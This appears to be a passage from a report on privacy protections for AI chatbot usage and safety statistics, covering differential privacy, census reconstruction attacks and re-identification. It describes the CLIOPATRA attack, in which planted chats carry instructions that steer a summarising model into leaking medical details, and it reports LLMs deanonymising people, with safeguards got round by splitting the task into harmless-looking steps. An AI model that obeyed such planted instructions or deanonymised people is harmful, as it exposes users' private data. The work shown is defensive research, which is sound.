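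Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared it with a simplified, non-private copy of Clio. At the loosest privacy setting, where the epsilons add up to 17, Urania's summaries covered 72% of the topics the non-private system found. At the strictest, where they add up to 5, the summaries covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even a small tightening reduced the number of summaries by 11% and topic coverage by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering systematically drops certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. That is a serious gap for safety statistics, because the dropped topics could include the rare failures a regulator is looking for.

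Language models acting as judges preferred the private summaries 62% to 70% of the time. This preference is weak evidence of accuracy, since both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored the summaries separately. Some private summaries were plainly wrong. For example, Urania filed under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology" a conversation in which a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian.

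Liu and colleagues ran a small privacy test using 100 artificial conversations they had written, one of them about a sensitive medical matter. They ran each system 200 times, included the sensitive conversation in half of the runs, and tried to detect its presence from the summaries. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect detection, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the non-private system. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, call this evidence of "significantly stronger protection". But with 200 runs, chance alone typically moves each score by about 0.04, so it could easily explain the gap. The test also used an epsilon of 21, at which the formal guarantee allows one conversation to make a result a billion times as likely. A later attack, *CLIOPATRA* (2026), was tested on a version of Urania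 without the noisy group sizes or the private choice of keywords.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, measured usefulness more directly by giving a language model only a system's published output and asking it questions about the underlying conversations. The model answered 3% to 23% of questions correctly with Urania's output, depending on the dataset and epsilon, and 53% to 72% with output from their own system, SHIP. SHIP starts from the questions, sorts conversations into relevant categories, and publishes an artificial table with approximately the same patterns as the real one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors SHIP, because Urania is meant for exploring data without set questions. A developer that already knows it wants counts of medical errors by severity would probably do better with fixed categories too.

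On real conversations, SHIP's accuracy was 63% at an epsilon of 1 and 59% at an epsilon of 10, which adds less noise, so noise was not the main obstacle in this test. But rare categories can disappear when a system has to discover them from noisy counts. SHIP asks a language model to suggest the missing categories, which restores them but does not make their counts more accurate.

With enough data, a very small epsilon is practical. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…*, used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini chatbot. Their statistics used a combined epsilon of at most 0.04 per conversation, so someone with 25 conversations in the data had a total epsilon of at most 1. They also dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The noise ruled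 out precise comparisons of how people worded their requests, but the broad patterns of use remained visible.

### Whether the guarantee is worth the lost accuracy

Supporters of differential privacy value it because it doesn't depend on a language model working as intended. Clio instructs a model to leave out personal details, and Liu and colleagues note that this may not work equally well with future models. Knop and Liu describe Urania's guarantee as "mathematical, not heuristic". Even if a user hides a malicious instruction in a conversation, the model that writes the final summary can't repeat details it never received. Lagzdin and Ramage similarly argue that if a developer asked a question designed to single out one user, the published noisy counts still wouldn't reveal the answer.

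Adding noise to published figures limits only what readers can learn from those figures. Google processes Recorder transcripts inside secure hardware to keep its own staff from reading them. If an employer keeps its employees' concerns in an ordinary database, adding noise to the annual report does not stop its staff from reading those concerns.

The main objection to differential privacy is that it removes detail. Anthropic wrote in its original paper on Clio that formal guarantees were difficult to apply, partly because Clio's text summaries were so rich. Liu and colleagues accept that differential privacy trades detail for protection, and hope that other clustering methods will preserve more of the smaller groups. The loss of accuracy for small groups was also central to the dispute over the 2020 US census. That loss seems acceptable for statistics on millions of conversations, but for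 a developer with eight people in each team, no epsilon gives both a useful team-level count and strong protection.

There is also no agreed value for epsilon. Dwork and colleagues treated it as a policy choice, and the Google projects described here use values from 0.04 to 21. NIST, the US standards agency, considers differential privacy relatively mature but says that a lack of standards makes it harder to use effectively. In March 2025 it published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations assess claims about it.

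Even the same epsilon can give different levels of protection, depending on how many surveys it covers. One developer might allow an epsilon of 1 for each quarterly staff survey, and another might allow 1 for all its surveys combined. Both could advertise "differential privacy with an epsilon of 1", but after five years, an employee who had answered every survey would have a total epsilon of 20 at the first company and 1 at the second.

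## Experiments that recover individuals from protected data

Researchers have tested these protections by trying to work out what a particular person said from published figures or summaries, then checking their answers against the truth. They also have to ask how often an intruder would have been right by guessing. The longest dispute over such an experiment, which concerns the 2010 US census, is mostly about that question.

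### Rebuilding census records from tables

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census. Many described single census blocks, the smallest areas it uses, and some blocks had only one resident. The Bureau's main protection was to swap some households with households elsewhere before making the tables. It was much stricter about individual records, releasing only a 10% sample that identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

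In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), all Census Bureau employees or contractors during the research, tested whether someone could reconstruct individual records from the published tables despite their confidentiality protections. Their simplest example is a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table shows that the resident is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Combining the tables gives his full record, which no single table contains.

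The same method works for larger blocks but requires software. Every published count gives an equation that the hidden records must satisfy, and a program searches for a set of records that satisfies all of them. For one block in Alabama, exactly one set of 16 records fits the published counts.

Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the published tables. With ages grouped into 38 bands, 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one possible set of records consistent with the tables. An intruder could confirm this from the published tables alone. In an earlier run with two fewer tables, such blocks held 83 million people, so the two extra tables exposed another 14 million. A developer that publishes employee concerns by team, then by subject, then by month and outcome gives an intruder the same kind of constraints to solve.

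The rebuilt records have no names. To add them, Abowd and colleagues matched each record's block, sex and age to a list of named people, then read each person's race and ethnicity from the matched record. With commercial data from around 2010, they made 166 million matches, and 41% were correct. They also simulated a much better informed intruder by taking the names, addresses and ages from the census itself, which produced 268 million matches, 78% of them correct.

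### How much of this was chance

The Census Bureau had earlier reported that 46% of the records it rebuilt in its database reconstruction experiment matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. In response, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, asked how many would have matched if the Bureau had not used the tables.

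Ruggles and Van Riper simulated 10,000 blocks with realistic sizes and ages, picked ages and sexes at random, and found a matching resident 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Census Bureau's 46%. They concluded that the Bureau's method did little better than a random number generator combined with a simple rule for race.

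Ruggles and Van Riper's comparison was weaker for blocks with fewer than ten people. There, random guesses matched on age and sex only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau matched just over 20% on all four characteristics. They acknowledged this gap but pointed out that the Bureau was still wrong almost 80% of the time, which they thought was probably because the key table gave ages in five-year groups. Abowd and colleagues' later results fit that explanation. Nationwide, 47% of their rebuilt records agreed with the census on exact age and the other characteristics, but 92% agreed when they used age bands.

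Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made the related objection that correctly predicting that a resident belongs to the majority race of their block is not evidence of an attack, because anyone can make such predictions and the census is supposed to make them possible.

Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing does about as well over the whole population. They argue that the average is the wrong measure, and report separate results for people who differ from their neighbours. The table shows how often each method was right for the well-informed intruder.

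| Method | Everyone matched | People unlike their neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuilt records | 78% | 95% |
| Guessing the block's most common race and ethnicity | 77% | 2.5% |
| Guessing in proportion to the block's population | 66% | 20% |

The right-hand column covers the 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity was not the most common on their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age band, and whose block had only one solution. The paper's abstract gives that total, but the attack matched 2.4 million of them, 2.3 million correctly. With the commercial data, it matched 560,000 correctly.

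I find this a convincing answer to the argument about chance. If one of these people had not filled in the census, the tables would have contained nothing from which to infer their race. The inference therefore depends on that person's own answer, and the EDPB's comparison of A(D) with A(D′) is meant to detect this dependence. In staff surveys, too, the lone engineer who disagrees with the team most needs protection, and an attack's average success rate is a poor measure of the risk to that engineer.

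Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving people different identities. This is hard to reconcile with the 97 million people whose records have only one solution when ages are grouped into bands. Exact ages within a band can still vary, which may explain part of the disagreement.

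According to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, there is no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, reports no other known successful attack of this type on real published statistics. Ruggles and Van Riper also doubt that anyone would bother, since race and age are often available elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues reply that they chose race only as an illustration, and that the same method could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adopted child. An employee's complaint about a manager is closer to those examples than to a person's age.

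### What would have protected the census

Abowd and colleagues then ran the attack against other protections. Swapping half of all households barely protected people unlike their neighbours. When the attack found a match for one of them, it was still right 78% of the time. The differentially private system the Bureau built for 2020 cut this to 22%, about the same as guessing in proportion to the block's population.

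Suppression did badly because it would have removed too much data. The Census Bureau's 1980 rules would have blanked out up to 84% of the cells in the four tables used to redraw voting districts. The remaining data would still have had no provable defence, because those rules did not include complementary suppression. A census with millions of tiny blocks is an extreme case, but a developer with many small teams would have the same difficulty.

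The Commerce Department rejected the Census Bureau's solution in June 2026, when it banned noise from all statistics published by the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* reproduces the order, under which merging categories is the preferred method and suppression is allowed only as a last resort. Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that the Census Bureau might have to publish fewer statistics as a result. By August, Census Bureau officials had conceded that the rule would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

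### Undoing k-anonymity

The census attack reconstructed records from tables, whereas Aloni Cohen's *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* (2022) examines records that are released directly after being blurred to make them k-anonymous. Cohen showed that k-anonymity can fail even if the publisher treats every attribute as a quasi-identifier, so the usual defense of a failed release, that the publisher overlooked one, does not always apply.

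The weakness arises because publishers blur data no more than necessary, to keep it useful. Suppose a program names the city whenever three records share one, and otherwise names only the region. Three records marked "Europe" then can't all be from London, because the program would have named the city. Cohen proved that for some datasets an intruder can combine many small inferences like this one and undo much of the blurring. The proof also covers ℓ-diversity and t-closeness, but it requires data with a suitable structure, so it doesn't show that every k-anonymous table can be reversed.

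Cohen also attacked a real release, a set of k-anonymous student records published by the online course provider edX. People who knew the methods well had prepared the records. Cohen identified three of the students using only public LinkedIn profiles, where people list the courses they have completed, and showed that thousands more were potentially vulnerable. AI developers' employees also have LinkedIn profiles, which often give a job title, an office and a start date.

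### Planting chats to get past a threshold

Clio withholds summaries of groups that contain too few conversations. *CLIOPATRA*, by researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, describes an attack in which an outsider gets around that threshold by adding their own conversations.

Suppose the system summarises only groups of at least 50 chats. An intruder who knows a few facts about someone writes 49 chats that resemble what that person probably asked. If the system groups these with the person's real chat, the group reaches 50 and the system publishes a summary. The planted chats also contain instructions that steer the summarising model towards including the person's private details.

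The researchers tested this on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. They wrote 100 artificial medical chats, each mentioning a patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history, and attacked them one at a time among 1,000 real chats from a public collection. The intruder knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had to pick the patient's disease from a list. A language model given only those facts, without Clio's summaries, guessed correctly 22% of the time.

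They ran the copy with four families of language models. In the table, the lower figure in each range comes from a simple text search of the summaries, and the higher figure from having a language model read them. In both versions, the intruder guessed when the summaries didn't help. The last two columns show a cautious version that answered only when a summary appeared to reveal the disease.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Correct out of 100 when always answering | Answers given when cautious | Correct answers when cautious |
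| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 34 to 39 | 17 | 17 |
| LLaMA | 37 to 42 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma | 37 to 44 | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen | 71 to 81 | 65 | 64 |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack extracted medical histories in up to 65% of cases with nearly 100% precision. That figure appears to come from the Qwen row, where the cautious intruder answered 65 times and was wrong once. The equivalent figure is 17% with Claude models, for which Anthropic designed Clio's instructions.

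The cautious results are more informative than the attack's overall score, much of which came from good guessing. When the researchers gave the guessing model some examples to learn from, its success rose from 22% to 36%, while the attack using text search on the Claude version rose only from 34% to 44%. Guessing doesn't explain the 17 correct answers out of 17 in the cautious results, since the original guessing model got only about four of those cases right. An intruder who knows which answers to trust is also much more dangerous than one who is right a third of the time and can't tell which answers are correct.

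A second test showed that the attack can expose a customer's secrets as well as an individual's medical history. The artificial chats in this test asked for help building an app for a named company and included a secret access key. An intruder who knew the company and the type of app recovered the key in 56 of 100 cases. The key was an easy target because each chat asked for it to appear unchanged.

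### How far the other defences held

Clio also uses a language model to rate each summary for privacy, and removes those that score 1 or 2 out of 5. The researchers gave this auditor 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score. The auditor's stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender were common facts, but these details are not common in combination.

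A human reviewer might notice a summary about one patient's symptoms, so the researchers made a disguised version of the attack, in which the published summary looked like an unrelated request but still contained the disease. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious attack produced an answer 25 times out of 100 with the disguise, and all of those answers were correct. Without the disguise, it produced an answer 26 times out of 100.

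Using a larger collection of chats was a better defence. With Claude models, the share of targets for which the attack could answer fell from 26% to 8% to 2% as the number of real chats rose from 1,000 to 10,000 to 100,000. The answers were all still correct, but 2% of 100 targets is only about two people, and guessing would have been right about half the time in those cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a leak in small collections but rather weak evidence of one in large collections.

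Differential privacy also helped. The cautious attack's answers were correct only 48% of the time with Claude models, and between 15% and 51% with the others, against a simplified Urania at an epsilon of 25. At an epsilon of 50, accuracy rose to 65% with Claude models and 100% with Qwen. Both epsilons are so high that they give almost no formal protection. The noise seems to have protected people mainly by putting wrong diseases into the summaries, so the intruder could no longer tell which answers to trust. One of the paper's three authors also worked on Urania, though others could easily repeat the comparison.

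### Whether anyone could do this to Anthropic

The researchers reported the attack to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and described some defences it was exploring. Anthropic published its position in August 2026 in the threat model for its research programme. There, it discusses planted conversations without mentioning the paper, and calls the attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward".

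It argues that an intruder would not know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking, because Anthropic announces the dates a study covers only after the study is over. The planted chats would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, form a tight group, and pass both automated and human review.

*CLIOPATRA* responds that some people would know a study's design in advance. Anthropic now runs studies for outside research groups, whose members could act on that knowledge or share it. Anthropic's threat model includes a malicious researcher who tries to misuse the study's questions, but not one who also plants chats. Its outside privacy audit did not test the attack either, because the auditors worked from summaries that Anthropic had already produced. On the effort required, the paper cites Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse as evidence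 that malicious actors already send very large numbers of conversations to Claude.

I think Anthropic's side of this argument is stronger for its current studies, mainly because they use only a sample of conversations. An intruder who plants more chats gets more of them into the sample, but doesn't make the target's chat any more likely to be included. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attack on one particular chat would fail 999 times out of 1,000 even without any other defence. An intruder willing to expose anyone has better odds, and the researchers leave that version of the attack to future work. Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users per group, so an intruder would need more accounts.

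Most of these defences disappear when a developer publishes figures on employees' concerns. There might be 200 concerns in a year rather than millions of chats, and the developer would count all of them instead of sampling. The publication date would be known in advance. If the reporting channel is anonymous and the threshold is ten, a manager could file nine invented concerns about their own team and wait. If a figure for the team appears, the manager learns, without using any hidden instructions, that at least one real person has complained. Counting only concerns from verified employees would stop this, but some staff would then be less willing to report.

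### When a summary quotes someone

A badly designed summary can reveal details without an attack like the planted chats, which had to trick a model into doing so. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this with 3,000 artificial conversations, 60% of which contained a planted marker such as an invented email address or phone number. A program sorted the conversations into 54 groups by topic and described each group by quoting examples from it.

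Of the 52 groups that contained markers, 50 had at least one in their published description. Mehta then withheld all groups with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an email address, a phone number, a postcode or one of the markers. No markers leaked after that, though the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32.

Mehta didn't test the two protections separately, but the threshold probably contributed little. The 32 groups that remained still held 93% of the planted markers, and a description that quotes one person can expose them whether the group has 25 members or 2,500. The threshold also counted conversations, not users. The deletion step's task was easy because it searched for patterns that Mehta had planted. Mehta acknowledges that such filters miss descriptions such as "the developer from Palo Alto" who posted about their startup on a certain date.

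### Identifying people from their own words

Descriptions of this kind are the main problem with publishing incident reports as text, and language models do not reliably remove them. In the first step of the system copied for the *CLIOPATRA* experiments, a model restated each chat under instructions to leave out personal information. With Claude's smaller model, 53% of the restated chats still gave the person's gender, 49% the disease and 22% the age. With Qwen, 92% still contained symptoms.

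Language models, however, are good at using such details. In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews with professionals about using AI at work, including 125 with scientists. Within weeks, Tianshi Li tested 24 of the interviews with scientists for *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), asking widely available models with web search to find the research each person described. The models linked six of the interviews to specific publications, which named their authors and in some cases pointed to one person. Li needed only a few ordinary prompts and got around the models' safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks.

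Six out of 24 is a rough estimate from a small group, and scientists are unusually easy to find because they publish their work. But language models have also identified people in other groups. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), by Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, used them to match pseudonymous accounts, for example by linking users of the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. The models picked out identifying details from people's posts, searched for similar profiles, then compared the best candidates. In the most favourable test, they found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at that accuracy.

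A person could have done much of this by hand, given several hours for each target. It now takes less work, so an intruder can try every narrative in a collection and follow up the few that produce a match. This weakens the assumption, behind many privacy judgements including the ICO's intruder test, that most people aren't worth the effort.

Incident narratives contain many of the details that make re-identification possible. In an invented example, an AI scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a discharge letter at a small coastal hospital in March, and a locum pharmacist catches the mistake. The report names nobody, but a local news story could identify the hospital, a staff page or an agency listing could identify the pharmacist, and the patient's family would recognise the case at once. A minimum cohort size does not help, because a narrative about one event always has a cohort of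 one.

The developer could reduce the report to fixed categories, such as "medical scribe, omission, caught before harm", and count those. Readers would then not learn how the mistake happened, which is often what another hospital needs to know. To keep the narrative, the developer could at least run the same kind of search on its own text before publishing and remove the details that led to a match. A match would be a good reason not to publish, but finding none would be weaker evidence that publishing is safe, because the hospital's staff know things that no web search will find, and next year's models will be able to search the same text again.

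## Usage and safety statistics that AI developers already publish

AI developers already publish many statistics about their users. Most describe ordinary use, such as which occupations rely on a chatbot and what people ask it for, and far fewer cover harm. Because these statistics come from large numbers of conversations, a minimum cohort size removes far less from them than it would from a table of 200 employee concerns. Classification errors and developers' decisions about what to count often limit the statistics more than privacy rules do.

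### How Anthropic Insights turns conversations into figures

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often Claude frustrates people who ask it for legal help, and why. The researcher writes a fixed set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets, and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. One question might be multiple choice, such as whether the user's frustration was low, medium or high, and another might be open-ended, such as what went wrong. Some questions, like how many messages the user sent, can be answered by ordinary software without Claude.

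The system tallies the multiple-choice answers. It converts each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses a standard algorithm called k-means to group similar answers into clusters. Each cluster must contain a minimum number of conversations and a minimum number of accounts, and the system merges or drops clusters that are too small. Claude writes a name and a short description for each remaining cluster, and a language model checks these for private details. When the results are for outside researchers, Anthropic's staff also read every cluster before sharing it. The researcher receives the descriptions, tallies and conversation counts, but not the conversations themselves.

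Counting accounts as well as conversations stops one heavy user from filling a cluster alone, but an account is only a rough stand-in for a person. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, drew on WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access. WildChat identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses, so the researchers removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, along with their 677,000 conversations, an average of 218 per address. The study also used Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, which identify people more reliably through logins and cookies.

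Merging small clusters keeps more conversations in the results, but it can hide a rare problem. If 12 users report that Claude invented a court deadline and the minimum cluster size is 20, the system might combine their reports with a larger group of complaints about legal formatting. The description of the combined cluster might not mention deadlines.

### The pilot with outside researchers

In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot with three outside groups: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models. Anthropic believes these were the first public independent studies by outsiders on an AI company's usage data. Each group designed its own study, and Anthropic ran it on conversations from April and May 2026. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

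| Partner | Sample | Clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Privacy does not seem to be the main reason for these losses. Anthropic's reviewers checked for privacy, safety and quality problems, but the only misuse clusters they withheld or edited described how users got around Claude's safeguards. They shared most of the clusters describing what people had tried to misuse Claude for. The Oxford percentages also leave out one question, which Anthropic removed entirely because it strongly suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

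The table covers only clusters that reached the reviewers. The system had already dropped or merged clusters below the minimums, so these percentages don't show how much the privacy thresholds removed.

Enough data remained for substantial findings. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. METR's sample covered the time before and after the release of a new Claude model, and its early results suggest that newer models save users more time. A threshold has little effect on findings about half of all conversations, or about averages across a quarter of a million of them.

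Privacy protections also made it harder for the outside groups to refine their questions. Anthropic's own researchers do this over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's real traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories in the full study. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations.

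The pilot also left out Team and Enterprise users and the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own products. All the conversations came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Its results therefore can't include an error by a bank's chatbot or a hospital's transcription tool built on the API, however many people it affected.

### The audit by Imperial College London

Before publishing the clusters, Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to use them to identify users or otherwise violate its threat model. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. They identified nobody and found no other violations.

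The specialists did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. When many unrelated people use the same tool, their conversations can contain the same distinctive phrases, and Claude may repeat those phrases in the cluster's description. Anthropic didn't count the link as a violation because the specialists couldn't connect the project to any particular person, small group or organisation. It still plans to raise its minimum number of users "substantially", so that only very widely used tools could show up this way. It also plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and to run its own tests of future releases using the specialists' method.

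This is good evidence that a skilled outsider would struggle to identify people from these clusters, but weaker evidence about other releases. The specialists did not test the planted conversations used in *CLIOPATRA*.

Anthropic thinks a private company tool is very unlikely to surface in the same way, partly because the pilot excluded business customers. That reason would not apply to a study of business accounts. If such a study required 50 accounts per cluster, 50 employees of one bank would meet the minimum, and a description that repeated a phrase from the bank's internal software could expose the bank. Anthropic's threat model counts linking an identifiable organisation to a non-public activity as a harm. To prevent this, a business study would need a minimum number of customers as well as a minimum number of accounts.

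The threat model is less strict about suppressed counts. Anthropic withholds any cluster with too few users, and any overlap between clusters with too few, but it accepts that readers can sometimes work out what is missing. In its example, readers can infer the one withheld "high" frustration conversation from the published figures of 70% and 29%. This rule is sensible for a random sample of strangers, because an intruder who learns that one unknown user was very frustrated can't connect that to anyone, but it would be a poor rule for a team of 12 who all know one another.

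Anthropic also argues that combining several studies would not help an intruder much, because each study uses its own random sample and time window. Anthropic would reconsider this view if it ran several studies on one sample or supported research that follows users over time.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude and what that means for work, has moved some way in that direction. Earlier editions used samples from a single week, but the June 2026 edition draws on conversations sampled every day. It also links survey answers from about 9,700 people to up to 20 of each person's Claude sessions. Roughly 30% of the respondents work in computing and mathematics and 23% in management, so the other 20 occupational groups average about 230 people each. Anthropic says it used privacy-preserving methods to link the data. Even so, splitting the smaller groups by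 country and career stage would soon leave only a few people in each cell.

### Published thresholds

Developers use very different minimums, partly because they apply them to different things. For OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers ran pre-approved queries in a secure environment that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

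*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.7 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026 and discarded any cluster with fewer than ten unique users.

| Publication | Minimum | What it applies to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's 2025 study | 100 users | Results of queries |
| Google's ATLAS | 10 users | Clusters of summarised interactions |
| Anthropic's 2026 pilot | Not given as a number | Conversations and accounts in each cluster |
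| Anthropic Economic Index | 200 conversations per country, 100 per US state | Estimates by place |

OpenAI's users don't necessarily have ten times as much protection as Google's, because Google also used other safeguards. It first removed contact details, financial records and health information, then summarised the interactions twice. It sorted the resulting clusters into standard lists of occupations and household activities, and allowed only a small team to see the final dataset. Many of the published figures cover whole occupations or countries and are based on far more than ten people. Anthropic's pilot released a written description of each cluster, so its protection depends more on how those descriptions are worded.

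At Google's scale, a threshold of ten affects only very rare kinds of interaction, since ten interactions are less than one in a million of the ATLAS sample. But a serious failure could be that rare. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice once in every two million interactions, the sample would contain about seven cases, and Google would discard them even if they all fell in the same cluster. A sample three times as large would contain about 22, so collecting more data can sometimes solve the problem without lowering the threshold.

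Discarding small clusters can also make a rare activity look nonexistent. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Google observed use above its minimum threshold in 68% of occupations. Some of the other 32% may have a few users whose clusters Google discarded.

The Economic Index uses minimums for a different purpose, to limit uncertainty in its estimates. Baselight, a data platform that hosts a copy of the index, lists minimums of 200 conversations per country and 100 per US state. Anthropic's January 2026 edition limits one chart to countries with at least 200 observations because estimates for countries with little use are uncertain, according to the chart's caption, which MarketNews reproduces.

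As a sample gets smaller, sampling error often becomes a problem before privacy does. If half of the sampled conversations from a country are about work, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 200 conversations, 10 points with 100, and 31 points with ten. An estimate from ten conversations would be nearly useless even if it exposed nobody. A complete count has no sampling error, so a privacy threshold can remove exact figures.

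The Economic Index data use the label "not_classified" both for figures that Anthropic withheld for privacy and for conversations that it couldn't classify, so readers can't always tell why data are missing. Separate labels would show how much the privacy rules had removed.

Microsoft has published broader categories. For one study it sorted about 200,000 Copilot conversations into a standard list of work activities, according to a comparison in *Where can AI be used?* (2026). OpenAI used the same list but combined the results into still broader groups before reporting them. Broad categories protect people because few such categories are small, but they also give readers less detail about what went wrong.

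Google has also published figures protected with random noise. Its study of image requests to Gemini used both noise and a minimum of 50 conversations per group, and its analysis of the Recorder app covers only people who switched on a setting called "Improve for everyone", as Lagzdin and Ramage explain. Both studies describe how people use a product, but a developer could publish rates of harm in the same way.

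### Rates of harm among users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses the estimate to study trends in harm and reports OpenAI's warning that such rare events are hard to measure and that small differences in method can change the numbers significantly.

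Privacy doesn't prevent OpenAI from publishing a rate like this. A rate of 0.15% is 1,500 people per million weekly users. Even with a threshold of 100 people, OpenAI could publish the rate for any country or age group with more than about 67,000 weekly users.

Misclassification is a much bigger source of error than the noise added to protect privacy. Suppose that 500 of a million users really show these signs, and that a classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. The classifier would report about 1,500 people, three times the true number. Differential privacy with an epsilon of 1 would usually change the count by no more than three. A developer could therefore add strong privacy protection to such a figure with almost no loss of accuracy, but readers would still need to know the classifier's error rate.

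OpenAI also published the percentages of "desired" and "undesired" responses that different models gave in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The incident-monitoring paper combined these percentages with the estimated number of such conversations each month to estimate how often ChatGPT responds badly. This required some strong assumptions, because one person can have several such conversations, and a conversation that continues into a second week may count twice. OpenAI measured the responses in conversations it described as challenging, so applying the percentages to all conversations about self-harm and suicide may overstate the number of failures.

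A single percentage can also mislead readers about a trend. If the share of bad responses falls from 4% to 2% while the number of conversations triples, the number of bad responses rises by half. Readers need the rate, the number of conversations and the method behind each to follow changes in both safety and total harm.

There may not be enough human reviewers to check a classifier's decisions. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. Human review also reduces users' privacy, because somebody has to read their conversations.

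Anthropic Insights avoids that drawback but is poorly suited to measuring rates of harm. Anthropic warns its research partners not to use cluster descriptions for strong claims about how common different harms are. The instructions for writing the descriptions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. It might describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy", or call a correct answer overconfident because it contained no caveats.

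The wording of a question can make this worse. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, the answers will include a fault for every conversation. The clusters will then make problems look far more common and serious than they are. Anthropic recommends including a "nothing notable" option, or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first.

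Even if the clusters were accurate, counts based on them would be unreliable. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. In Anthropic's original tests, about 3% of conversations were in clusters that didn't clearly describe them. Those tests covered only conversation topics, so Anthropic warns against citing their accuracy figures to support judgments about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, the judgments that matter most for safety. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, then using the clusters to understand what each category contains.

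### Bans and moderation counts

Developers also count the actions they take against users, such as banning accounts. These totals are usually too large to expose anyone, but they are hard to interpret. The number of bans can rise because more people are misusing a model or because the developer has become better at catching them. One person may also be banned several times by opening new accounts. A new filter could likewise increase reports of child sexual abuse material without any change in users' behaviour.

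*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, shows that outsiders can do little with such figures. It combined OpenAI's moderation actions and reports with Anthropic's account bans into an index of incidents from 2023 to 2025, then compared the index with growth in usage. Incidents fell relative to usage, which is consistent with safer products, but the paper calls the index a weak measure because it mixes very different signals that are biased in opposite directions.

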